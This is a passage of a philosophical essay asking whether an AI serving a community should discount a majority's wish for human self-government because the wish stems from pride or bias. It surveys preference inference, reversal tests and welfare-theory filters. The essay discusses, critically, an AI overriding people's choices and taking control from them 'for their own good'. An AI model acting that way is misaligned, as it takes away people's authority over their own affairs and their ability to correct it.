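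Designers could also make this choice without noticing. Suppose the AI's model of the world records health, safety, income and free time but not who made the decisions. No reward function defined on that model can assign value to authorship, so the AI will have to treat her votes as some kind of mistake.

Letting Clara choose the assumptions does not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values change with details as trivial as question order, and that they are partly blind to their own biases. Asking her is still worthwhile, but someone has to decide when to rely on her answers.

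So even if the investigators are right that pride explains Clara's votes, they haven't shown that her votes are a mistake. Pride may lead her to overrate human judgement, in which case it belongs in the planner. It may also lead her to care about humans governing themselves, as a carpenter's pride leads him to care about making his own furniture. Then it belongs in the reward.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". They add that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. If Clara's reward includes authorship, taking control deprives her of something she wants, but an AI whose designers have classified her wish as an error will count taking control as pure gain.

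### Inferring preferences and biases together

Despite these difficulties, researchers can make progress by adding plausible assumptions. In an early attempt, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program to infer preferences, false beliefs and one particular bias at the same time (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, 2016).

The program tracks a person crossing a grid to get lunch. The choices include a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The walker may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed shop is open. The walker may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

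A naive walker doesn't foresee this change of heart. He sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. A sophisticated walker knows he would give in, so he takes a longer route to the cafe.

The program takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates, types of walker and amounts of random error, and calculates how likely each would be to produce the observed path. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination is. In one test, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, and the program gave a 59% probability that he preferred the cafe. A version that left out the bias inferred that he preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as random error.

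Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew all the relevant facts, and these people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people, who were not told this, wrote their own explanations. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three, although temptation came below false beliefs and simple preference. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe.

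The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. It does suggest that people don't simply assume someone prefers what he chooses most often. But agreement with human judges shows only that the program's assumptions match theirs, not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues call their work a first step and list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

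They also had to assume that the walker was a consistent planner, a naive discounter or a sophisticated one, and that every value within a fixed range was equally likely before any evidence came in. To use this method on Clara, designers would have to include authorship among the possible wants and overconfidence among the possible errors, and then decide how likely each was to begin with.

Choices like the sophisticated walker's longer route can be useful evidence. Suppose Clara campaigns for a constitutional ban on delegating decisions to the AI because she expects to find its help hard to refuse on a busy day. Her campaign is some reason to think that she values authorship and that convenience is the temptation, although she might also want the ban because she overrates human rule.

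### What has followed in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have modelled more kinds of error, but they still have to assume something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who fail to notice things such as ice on the road. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reproduced their driving poorly, even when its model of the drivers could include a liking for driving on ice. The new method could often recover the biases, but Banerjee and colleagues had supplied what the drivers wanted. In Clara's case both the wants and the biases are unknown, and the paper leaves inferring them together to future work.

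In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested their method on 52 real people crossing a simulated street and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The method infers what people want and how far ahead they plan in each situation, assuming that what they want stays the same as their planning changes. It correctly predicted 64.7% of people's actions on the street, compared with 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 62.9%.

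Every row of Clara's table predicts her votes perfectly, so better prediction does not show that the inferred wants are correct. But the inferred foresight correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which is evidence from outside the task that the method measures something real about how people plan.

People may also still be learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can find out which option is best for a learner by assuming only that the learner's mistakes become negligible on average, but cannot in general find out how much better that option is. Estimating the strength of a preference requires a more specific assumption, roughly that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This matters for Clara, because an AI weighing authorship against 20 units has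 to know whether authorship is worth 5 units to her or 25.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias has a more direct test, which needs no model of the whole person. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, illustrate the bias with a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, much less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

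The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing some quantity would be bad. If they also think that changing it in the opposite direction would be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. Few levels have this property, so without an explanation we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord use the example of human intelligence. Most people who think that raising it would make things worse also think that lowering it would.

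Some people can explain why they prefer to keep things as they are. The United States might reasonably keep its customary units, even though the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. A change might also carry a large risk for a small expected gain.

To apply the test to the authorship wish, let the quantity be the share of public decisions that machines make. Suppose software makes 10% of them in Clara's community, such as how to time traffic lights and schedule hospital shifts, and Clara opposes raising the share to 20%. The next step is to ask her whether she would like to lower it to zero.

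If she would, she passes the test. Bostrom and Ord say the same of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. If Clara thinks 10% is just right, she needs a reason, such as that the school budget is worth a citizen's time and traffic lights are not. Saying that the community has always done it this way would not be enough.

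So the test is hardest on people who defend the present mixture of human and machine decisions, because they have to explain why the ideal mixture happens to be the current one. Someone who wants humans to decide everything doesn't have this problem, because her ideal is at one end of the scale. She could still be proud or overconfident, but the test does not detect that.

### The double reversal test

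Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for people who oppose a change because it is risky or hard to make. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, so everyone takes a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Poisoning the water again to prevent this would be absurd. If it is good to end up with the higher intelligence, it would probably have been good to take the therapy even without the poison.

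A version for Clara might go like this:

1. A solar storm disables the software that makes 10% of the community's decisions.
2. To restore the old balance, the community gives the AI a different 10%, including the school budget.
3. The old software comes back. If nobody does anything, machines will now make 20% of the decisions.
4. The community can take the school budget back from the AI or leave it there.

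If Clara would leave it, she has a strong reason to think delegating the school budget would have been acceptable without the storm. Her original opposition then looks like attachment to the 10% figure. I suspect many of the 550 would be in this position, especially if the schools were doing well.

But Clara can also say that humans should take the budget back. This isn't absurd, because restoring the old level of authorship means citizens return to a job they used to do, whereas restoring the old level of intelligence meant poisoning people. She might even have objected at step 2 and suggested that humans do more of the work themselves.

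Bostrom and Ord also imagine repeating the test through a series of disasters, each leaving intelligence higher than before. A series of storms could similarly leave machines making every decision. Clara would then have to say where she would have stopped. "Before humans lost the final say" seems a reasonable answer, although she might find it hard to identify which storm caused that loss.

### When the current state has value of its own

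The reversal tests concern whether a change would have good consequences. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside the view that the value of a state of affairs depends on how it came about. People who want humans to author the future hold a view of this kind. They think a prosperous society that humans built differs in value from an equally prosperous one that an AI built for them. The tests can still show whether Clara applies this view consistently, but not whether it is wrong.

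Reversal tests are also less useful for large changes. Bostrom and Ord concede that a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. A move from 10% to 20% AI rule therefore makes a better test case than a move to complete AI rule, which is what the community is considering. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overestimate how widely the test is useful and overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof.

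In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) goes further and argues that it can be fully rational to prefer something because it is the status quo. He relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. For example, in the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten new ones, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first. If human self-government is valuable in this way, Clara has a reason to keep it whether or not it produces better results.

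Nebel calls this only a partial defense, because the reason to keep what exists may not outweigh the benefits of change. Cohen's principle doesn't settle whether existing self-government is worth 20 units a year. It could also count against Clara's position. If the AI took over and governed well for a generation, its government would become a valuable existing thing too, and people would have the same kind of reason to keep it.

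Nebel thinks we have good evidence of status quo bias when someone would stop preferring something on learning that it was not the status quo. Suppose Clara had grown up under AI rule. If she would still give up 20 units a year to bring back human government, her preference for it does not come from attachment to the status quo. If she would instead defend AI rule as firmly as she now defends human government, it probably does.

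Even then, Clara's preference need not be irrational. Nebel argues that if all reasons come from what people want, a preference for the status quo is no more irrational than any other. People often keep such a preference when they are better informed, and designers who stipulate that it doesn't count are assuming what they need to show. To justify discounting it, they need a view about what is worth wanting, which they cannot get from observing Clara.

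## Which preferences welfare theory counts and whether origin matters

Designers deciding which wants matter would naturally look to theories of welfare. A person's welfare is how well her life goes for her. Philosophers and economists have proposed many rules for deciding which of her preferences bear on it, and an AI with a filtered-preference target could use any of them.

### Preferences as welfare and preferences as evidence

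On the constitutive view, welfare consists in getting what you prefer. The simplest version counts whatever people actually prefer. If Clara prefers human rule, then human rule makes her better off, whether her preference came from pride, her grandmother or a head injury.

This version can explain why the pesto is bad for the diner with the nut allergy. She wants the pesto, but she wants to avoid illness much more, so serving it frustrates her stronger preference. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions this defence but prefers a stricter version. He thinks welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. These preferences must also be reasonably consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea could keep paying to swap drinks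 and end up with the one she started with.

Neither of Fumagalli's requirements concerns the psychological process that produced a preference. On his view, Clara's pride matters only if it stops her from taking in the figures of 100 and 80 units, or if it makes her preferences conflict.

Other theorists treat preferences as evidence of welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012) that satisfying a preference never in itself makes someone better off, however informed and rational the preference is. But people often know what is good for them, and Hausman and McPherson argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that preferences reliably indicate welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what serves them.

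On this evidential view, a preference's origin matters. A man's order in a restaurant is usually good evidence of what he will enjoy. If he ordered oysters to impress his date, the order is much weaker evidence, although he may enjoy them anyway.

The authorship wish seems to fail both of Hausman and McPherson's conditions. Overconfident people are poor judges of how much they will lose under human rule. People who want humanity to author its future may also not be thinking about their own interests, which would make the wish weaker evidence of their welfare even if they had no biases. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare, although he thinks rights and justice also matter to policy.

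However, weak evidence that human rule is good for Clara is not evidence that it is bad for her, and the 20 units leave out any value in deciding for oneself. An AI that disregarded her wish would still need another way to find out whether taking part in government makes her life better.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that the evidential view is incomplete until someone shows that people's self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of their welfare, or at least the best evidence available. Fumagalli, drawing on Sarch, doubts that anyone can show this without a theory of welfare. To check a thermometer, you need some other way of telling the temperature. Clara will look like a poor judge of her own good if designers check her preferences against health, safety, income and free time, but a good judge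 if they think governing oneself is part of a good life.

Hausman answers that we don't need a full theory of welfare, because we already know that things such as health and enjoyment generally contribute to it. Fumagalli replies that such generalities don't help where theories of welfare disagree. His reply is convincing here because those theories disagree about authorship. Designers may hope to stay neutral about what well-being is, as many policy-makers do. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, asks whether the evidential view justifies this neutrality. It apparently doesn't in the case of the authorship wish, because the investigators' finding about pride counts against the wish only once the designers have decided what is good for people.

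### Hostile and dirty preferences

Philosophers designed some of the best-known preference filters to exclude preferences far nastier than the wish to author the future. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recalls Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's satisfaction might have to recommend removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that no real bigots have desires intense enough to produce this result. Chang points out that weak desires would suffice if there were enough bigots. If expulsion reduces each victim's satisfaction by 1,000 units and raises each bigot's by one, it increases total satisfaction once there are just over 1,000 bigots per victim.

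The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards a sadist does not require helping him hurt anyone.

Harsanyi's list of excluded preferences does not include pride, and wanting humans to decide is not hostile in itself. His filter would exclude the wish only when someone holds it out of spite, for example because human rule will annoy the 350. Someone who would rather have 80 units than see a machine do better is a borderline case. This is envy, but Harsanyi was worried about people harming one another, and the only people harmed by envy of a machine may be the 450 adults who lose benefits because of it.

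Fumagalli notes that some philosophers reject moral filters like this one because what is good for a person is separate from what is morally good. A sadist, for example, may enjoy hurting people. Harsanyi's rule is therefore best understood as a rule about which welfare deserves to count, and designers who adopt it need a list of bad motives they are willing to defend on moral grounds.

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin 1995) defends a more general approach. Totals of utility do not distinguish between feeding a starving man and indulging his sadism, so philosophers often conclude that people need rights to protect them from each other's perverse preferences. Goodin thinks they should first try to clean, or "launder", the preferences. He argues that a preference is more than the bare ranking of outcomes economists usually take it to be, and that we hesitate to launder preferences only because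 we don't know what they consist of. Chang reports that he also points out that information about why people want something is still information about their utilities. So even a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by utility alone, may consider where a preference came from.

Preference laundering is the most encouraging approach for someone who wants to use the investigators' findings. But finding that pride underlies the wish to author the future does not establish that pride is a motive to filter out. Few people would want to filter out the pride of a carpenter who cares about making his own furniture. Designers who launder preferences need a view about which motives are objectionable, and the people whose preferences they launder may not share it.

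### Preferences that would change

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way to filter desires without a list of bad motives. He asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, in a calm state and without anyone pressing a view on her. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

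Brandt thought that a desire is likely to fade if it has certain origins, such as false beliefs, attitudes absorbed from parents or culture, or severe deprivation in childhood. On his approach, such an origin is a reason to suspect the desire, but if the desire survives the exercise, its origin no longer counts against it.

Clara's support for human rule would probably fade to the extent that it comes from overrating human skill. Her pride is harder to predict. Dwelling on the wars and famines that human governments have caused might end her wish to govern, but dwelling on what it would be like to obey a ruler nobody could out-argue might strengthen it. All of these facts seem relevant, so designers would have to decide how much attention she should give to each. They would also have to assume that it is a good sign when a preference survives the facts, though a prejudice drilled into a small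 child may survive any number of them and a fragile but admirable hope may not. The full-information theories that Sobel criticizes take Brandt's idea further.

Another filter, from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), excludes adaptive preferences, which a person has unconsciously adjusted to fit the options available. In the fable behind the title, for example, a fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguished such preferences from those a person changes deliberately, as when someone decides to live simply. If adaptive preferences counted, a government could satisfy everyone by taking away their options and waiting for them to stop minding.

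People may have come to like human rule partly because, until recently, there was no other kind. But the 550 have now had the chance to choose the AI and turned it down. If their preference were merely sour grapes, we would expect many of them to change their minds once they had that choice. So Elster's filter mostly does not exclude their wish. Status quo bias, however, can persist even when people have alternatives.

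Elster's idea is a bigger problem for the claim that the 550 would soon be grateful for an override. If the AI took over for good and people came to like it, their contentment might be an adaptive preference too.

Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* examines how to measure a person's welfare when their preferences can change. In one example, Paul has an artist's preferences. On a scale from 0 for the worst life he can imagine to 1 for the best, he rates becoming a successful banker with a banker's preferences at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate his life at 1. Using the later rating ignores Paul's present interest in what sort of person he becomes, while using the earlier one judges the banker's life by values he would no longer hold. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare instead by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognize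 as valuable.

The 550 are like Paul, except that nobody forces Paul's preferences to change. Voorhoeve says that coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment might discredit a person's later view of her own welfare. People's gratitude after an override that nobody could refuse or reverse would therefore be poor evidence that it had been good for them.

### Purification and the missing rational agent

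Behavioural economists study how people's choices depart from the standard model of rational choice. Many still want to use preferences as a guide to welfare, so they practise what Hausman calls preference purification. They try to work out what a person would have chosen without mistakes or bias, and treat satisfying that preference as the goal. In Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's version, this hypothetical person has full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

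Purification looks like bad news for the authorship wish. Hausman lists overconfidence and status quo bias by name among the flaws that distort preferences.

The method works well in simple cases. Some households buy their energy from a supplier that charges more for the same product. We can safely assume they would rather pay less, so their choice is a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept cases like this but argue that most are different. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told the mug is already yours is hardly a reason to value it at more than twice as much, but this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

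According to Infante and colleagues, purification assumes that each of us has an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a shell of human psychology. They find no psychological basis for this agent. The processes people use to make decisions don't have to produce consistent preferences, and if they do, that needs explaining as much as a bias does.

To test the assumption, they imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. There is no known formula for weighing one against the other, so he may find that neither is better overall. If he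 then feels like taking whichever is more prominent, he can do so without violating any principle of sound reasoning, so removing Joe's flaws has not revealed which dessert he truly prefers.

The same could be true of Clara. Suppose she would accept a loss of up to 25 units a year to keep human rule, but only up to 10 to bring it back if the AI were already in charge. The difference looks like status quo bias. The actual loss is 20, so the AI should leave the decisions to humans if her true figure is 25 and take over if it is 10. The AI can know that she is biased without knowing which figure the bias has distorted, and she might have no exact figure even if she reasoned perfectly.

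Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, develops Hausman's example of a woman who wants to stay healthy and knows that fruit is the healthy choice, but chooses cake. Beck points out that her attitudes are inconsistent. He defines her purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were made consistent with as little change as possible. This definition starts from the attitudes she already has and doesn't require finding an inner agent beneath them.

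There may be more than one way to purify a person's preferences. A woman who intends both to eat cake and to stay healthy could drop either intention, and each option takes one change. Beck follows Hausman and McPherson in treating purified preferences as evidence of welfare, so he can use other evidence to break the tie. Health is generally good for people, so she should probably have fruit instead of cake.

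Breaking the tie is harder in Clara's case. Suppose she wants humans to decide, wants the community to be as healthy as possible, and believes it would be healthier under the AI. She could become consistent by giving up her wish for human rule or by settling for a community that is healthy enough. The truism that health is good for people supports giving up human rule, while the truism that people generally do better with some control over their lives supports settling for less health. Beck's method does not rank these truisms by importance.

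Fumagalli makes a more modest defence, arguing that economists can often find a range even when they can't find an exact figure. He uses an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, on which one option is clearly better for a person if she never chooses the other when both are available. Clara would choose human rule at any loss below 10 units and AI rule at any loss above 25, whichever was already in place. Between those figures, her choices don't settle which is better for her unless she has demonstrably misunderstood the options. This seems an honest way to deal with her inconsistency, but it leaves the question open at a loss of 20 units.

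Both defences succeed by dropping any test of how a preference arose. Beck asks whether a person's attitudes fit together, and Fumagalli asks whether her preferences are informed and reasonably consistent. A proud woman who knows the relevant facts and doesn't contradict herself passes both tests. So the forms of preference purification that best survive the criticism by Infante and colleagues are also the least useful for dismissing the wish to author the future on the grounds that it comes from pride or bias.

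### Wishes about other people

A wish may also seem irrelevant to someone's welfare because of what it is about. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person gets or does herself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get or do. He thought that a utilitarian calculation should leave out external preferences because including them counts some people twice.

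In one of Dworkin's examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and another 10 will use neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts everyone, the pool wins by 50 to 45. Dworkin objects that the swimmers have won because other people think well of them, which gives their wishes more weight than those of the theatregoers. H. L. A. Hart replied that this isn't double counting, because the town counts each of the ten admirers once, and leaving them out would mean not counting them at all.

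The authorship wish is partly personal and partly external. Clara's wish to have a say in how she is governed is personal, but her wish that humans should also govern the 350, who would rather have the AI, is external. The community has only one set of institutions, so the AI cannot satisfy the first wish without also satisfying the second. Dworkin's filter would also exclude the external preferences of any of the 350 who want the AI to rule for the good of their proud neighbours.

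The filter removes external preferences whether or not they rest on pride or bias, and some of these are among people's best preferences. For example, it removes the wish to end slavery for the sake of the slaves. Designers might accept this if they want the AI to divide benefits fairly, but it makes less sense if they want the AI to care about everything that people care about.

### Whether a wish about humanity is good for anyone

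Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, addresses a related difficulty for the constitutive view. The scope problem is that people want many worthwhile things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. Suppose you meet a sick stranger on a train and hope that she recovers. Years later she does, and you never hear about it. You got what you wanted, but it is hard to believe that her recovery made you better off.

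This problem especially affects the authorship wish. Clara may want humans to be making the decisions in 500 years, but it is not obvious how events that far off could improve her life. Counting every wish towards welfare would also make self-sacrifice impossible. If Clara gave up health and income so that humanity could govern itself, she would be doing what she most wanted, and so would count as having sacrificed nothing.

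Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds a fourth element, the person for whose sake the agent has it. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. These are different desires, even if they are equally strong. Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it for her own sake.

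Barrett argues that you can want something for someone's sake without wanting it as a means to anything else. You might want a friend's child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for no one's sake in particular, and in each case want it for itself. This is his reply to the suspicion that the father who wants the award for his own sake really wants a warm glow, and wants the award only as a means to it. His solution might still seem circular if wanting something for your sake just meant wanting it because it is good for you. The two are different, because a parent can want her son to be virtuous, for his sake, while admitting that he would be better off as a villain.

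Applied to the 550, this gives several results:

- Someone who wants a share in governing because that is the kind of life she wants for herself is better off under human rule.
- Someone who wants human rule for humanity's sake, or for no one's sake in particular, is not made better off by it, however admirable the wish is.
- Someone who wants human rule for the sake of the 350 does not thereby make it good for them, since they do not want it for their own sake.

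A person who wants humans in charge because she cannot bear to come second to a machine wants this at least partly for her own sake, so her wish bears on her welfare. A selfless wish for the same outcome does not bear on the welfare of the person who holds it. Designers who removed wishes that come from pride and then applied Barrett's rule to the rest could discard both.

A debunker could still call the proud wish worthless, like a wish to have exactly 92 friends. Barrett treats worthless desires as a separate problem and leaves it to other philosophers. He also leaves open whether events after a person's death can benefit her, though he is inclined to think they can't. If he is right, most of what the authorship wish concerns will happen too late to benefit the 550.

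This shows that serving people's welfare is different from serving their preferences, not that an AI should ignore selfless wishes. If someone wants humans to stay in charge on humanity's behalf, an AI that aims only at welfare has no reason to keep them in charge for her sake. An AI that aims to satisfy people's actual preferences does have a reason, because that is what she wants.

### Discounting suspect welfare without ignoring it

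The filters discussed so far mostly either include a preference or exclude it. Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, looks for an option between these two. He calls welfare unauthorized if it comes from a source that a moral theory treats as suspect, such as malice. A person's reconstructed welfare is her full welfare without the unauthorized part.

In his example, Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. Disco gives each of them 60 units. Opera gives Maria nothing, because she dislikes it, and gives Robert 120, half of which is malicious pleasure at her discomfort. The totals are equal, but it seems wrong to make Maria suffer for the sake of Robert's malice. Now suppose Maria also has a meddlesome wish for Robert to listen to opera, strong enough that opera gives her 70 units. If we ignored all the suspect welfare, we would have to choose disco, which would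 leave both of them worse off.

Vallentyne's procedure handles both cases:

1. Find the options that would be permissible if only reconstructed welfare counted.
2. Rule out any option that gives someone less full welfare than she would have under every one of those.
3. Choose among the remaining options by full welfare.

Applying the procedure to the community shows what difference a discount can make. Each adult gets 0.1 units a year under AI rule and 0.08 under human rule. Suppose that human authorship is worth another 0.05 units to each of the 550, and that the designers treat all of this as unauthorized because it comes from pride. Human authorship is worth nothing to the 350. The 100 who are indifferent must value it at 0.02, which exactly offsets their loss under human rule, and we assume their reasons are respectable. The table gives full welfare for each option, including one in which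 the 550 compensate the 350 for their losses.

| Option | The 550 | The 350 | The 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rule | 55 | 35 | 10 | 100 |
| Human rule | 71.5 | 28 | 10 | 109.5 |
| Human rule with compensation | 64.5 | 35 | 10 | 109.5 |

If only reconstructed welfare counted, AI rule would score higher, 100 to 82. Plain human rule is then ruled out because it makes the 350 worse off than AI rule would. Human rule with compensation makes nobody worse off than AI rule and has a higher total, so the AI should give the proud 550 the human rule they want and make sure they compensate the 350. Each of the 550 would give up about 0.013 units and still be better off than under AI rule.

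This seems better than dropping the wish. If all 1,000 adults wanted human rule out of pride, a filter that removed the wish would have the AI take over against the wishes of everyone it was supposed to serve. Vallentyne's procedure avoids this result, and Chang's theory avoids it in another way. He shows how a theory of fairness can give priority to the Pareto principle, the principle that a state of affairs is better if everyone prefers it. The fairness rules then apply only when people's preferences conflict.

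Vallentyne doubts that his conditions are exactly right, and concedes that the ban on making anyone worse off may be implausible when very many people would gain a lot. If compensation were impossible, a single adult who preferred the AI could deny the other 999 human rule for the sake of 0.02 units. The procedure also assumes there is one correct way to subtract the suspect part of someone's welfare. Clara's pride may be so mixed up with her love of self-government that nobody could say what would be left without it.

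Vallentyne does allow origin to matter. He suggests that a theory might correct an excessive concern with being richer than other people if the person chose to develop it, but leave it intact if it came from biology or early childhood, because then the person isn't to blame for it. By that standard, showing that evolution or upbringing produced the pride of the 550 would be a reason to count their wish in full.

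### What each filter requires of designers

Under every preference filter, showing that the authorship wish has a bad origin is not enough reason for an AI to discard it. Each filter also requires the designers to make a further assumption, and some of these assumptions are much harder to defend than others.

| Approach | Verdict on the authorship wish | What designers must assume |
|---|---|---|
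| Actual preferences constitute welfare | It counts in full | Getting what one wants is good for one, whatever caused the want |
| Preferences are evidence of welfare (Hausman and McPherson) | It is weak evidence, because of bias and because it is not only about people's own interests | They know enough about welfare to recognize a good judge of it |
| Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences | It counts, except where it is spite or perhaps envy | Their list of bad motives is morally right, and the AI can detect them |
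| Laundering (Goodin) | It depends on whether pride is dirt | They can tell clean motives from dirty ones |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | Support based on error fades, and pride may survive | The AI can predict what would survive, and survival shows that a desire is worth satisfying |
| Elster's adaptive preferences | It mostly counts, because people kept it when offered an alternative | The AI can tell unconscious adjustment from a considered choice |
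| Purification by removing biases | It may go, or there may be no answer | A definite preference lies beneath the bias |
| Purification by information and consistency (Beck, Fumagalli) | It counts if it is informed and consistent | They know which facts matter and how to break ties |
| Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences | The wish to take part counts, and the wish that others live under human rule does not | The AI can separate the two, and should ignore people's concern for others |
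| Desires for one's own sake (Barrett) | The proud wish counts, and the selfless one does not | The AI should serve welfare alone, and can tell for whose sake people want things |
| Discounting (Vallentyne) | It counts if nobody else has to pay for it | They can subtract the suspect part, and the winners can compensate the losers |

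## Asking whether people stand by the wish once they know its origin

Designers who filter preferences by their origin have to decide which motives are bad. They could instead let people judge their own motives. An AI with an endorsed-preference target would serve Clara's wish for human rule if she still stood by it after someone told her that it came largely from pride.

This approach relies on meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave them a central role in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), where he compared two people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving, struggles against it, and feels overpowered when he gives in. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it weakened. Their cravings may have the same physical cause, but Frankfurt thought the willing addict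 had made his craving his own by endorsing it.

Pride can work the same way. Suppose Martin, another of the 550, learns that he wants human rule mainly because he can't bear to lose to a machine. He finds this petty and wishes it had no influence on him. Clara learns the same about herself but sees nothing wrong with it, because she thinks people ought to be too proud to let someone else run their affairs. Both wishes have the same origin, but an AI that targets endorsed preferences would discount Martin's and serve Clara's.

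Asking people this question also avoids debunking too many wishes, since nearly everyone who learns the evolutionary origin of their wish to be healthy still stands by it. Designers only need to find out which wishes people disown once they know the origin, so they can do without a theory of why pride is a worse origin than natural selection.

### Fred's hatred of Steve

Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to a more violent wish. Fred, who earlier asked for the wrong box, has decided to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky then imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding four things:

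- Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the talk of protecting others is a rationalization.
- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody. He imagines doing so by turning into a being of pure energy, but the hope would grow stronger even after he learned that such beings are a myth.
- If Fred's hatred faded, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it.

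Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's "volition", Yudkowsky's word for what Fred wants in the sense that matters to someone trying to help him. Yudkowsky's rule is to ask "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before asking what Fred would have an AI do.

Hatred discredits the plan here only because Fred himself rejects hatred as a reason to kill. Martin likewise rejects pride as a reason for the wish. Clara does not, so hearing more from the investigators about her pride would give her no reason to drop it.

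The example is a little too easy, since nobody should help Fred kill Steve even if Fred approved of his own hatred. Yudkowsky says he would refuse in any case, and asks only whether the murder would count as helping Fred. Similarly, Clara's endorsement shows that she wants human rule, but not what the AI owes to the 450 neighbours who never asked for it.

Fred also never gets to answer the question himself. Yudkowsky predicts his answer, and admits that Fred might need a long education before he agreed with it. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred told a human friend "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the friend should accept that, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions, because it could kill Fred if it warned him that his wish was dangerous and then granted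 it when he told it to stop arguing.

That worry is much weaker in Clara's case. Under her wish, each adult would lose a fifth of their annual benefits, and the community can reverse the decision at next year's vote. It seems reasonable to ask her and accept her answer, even if it would be reckless to do so with a wish that might kill her.

### When preferences and meta-preferences conflict

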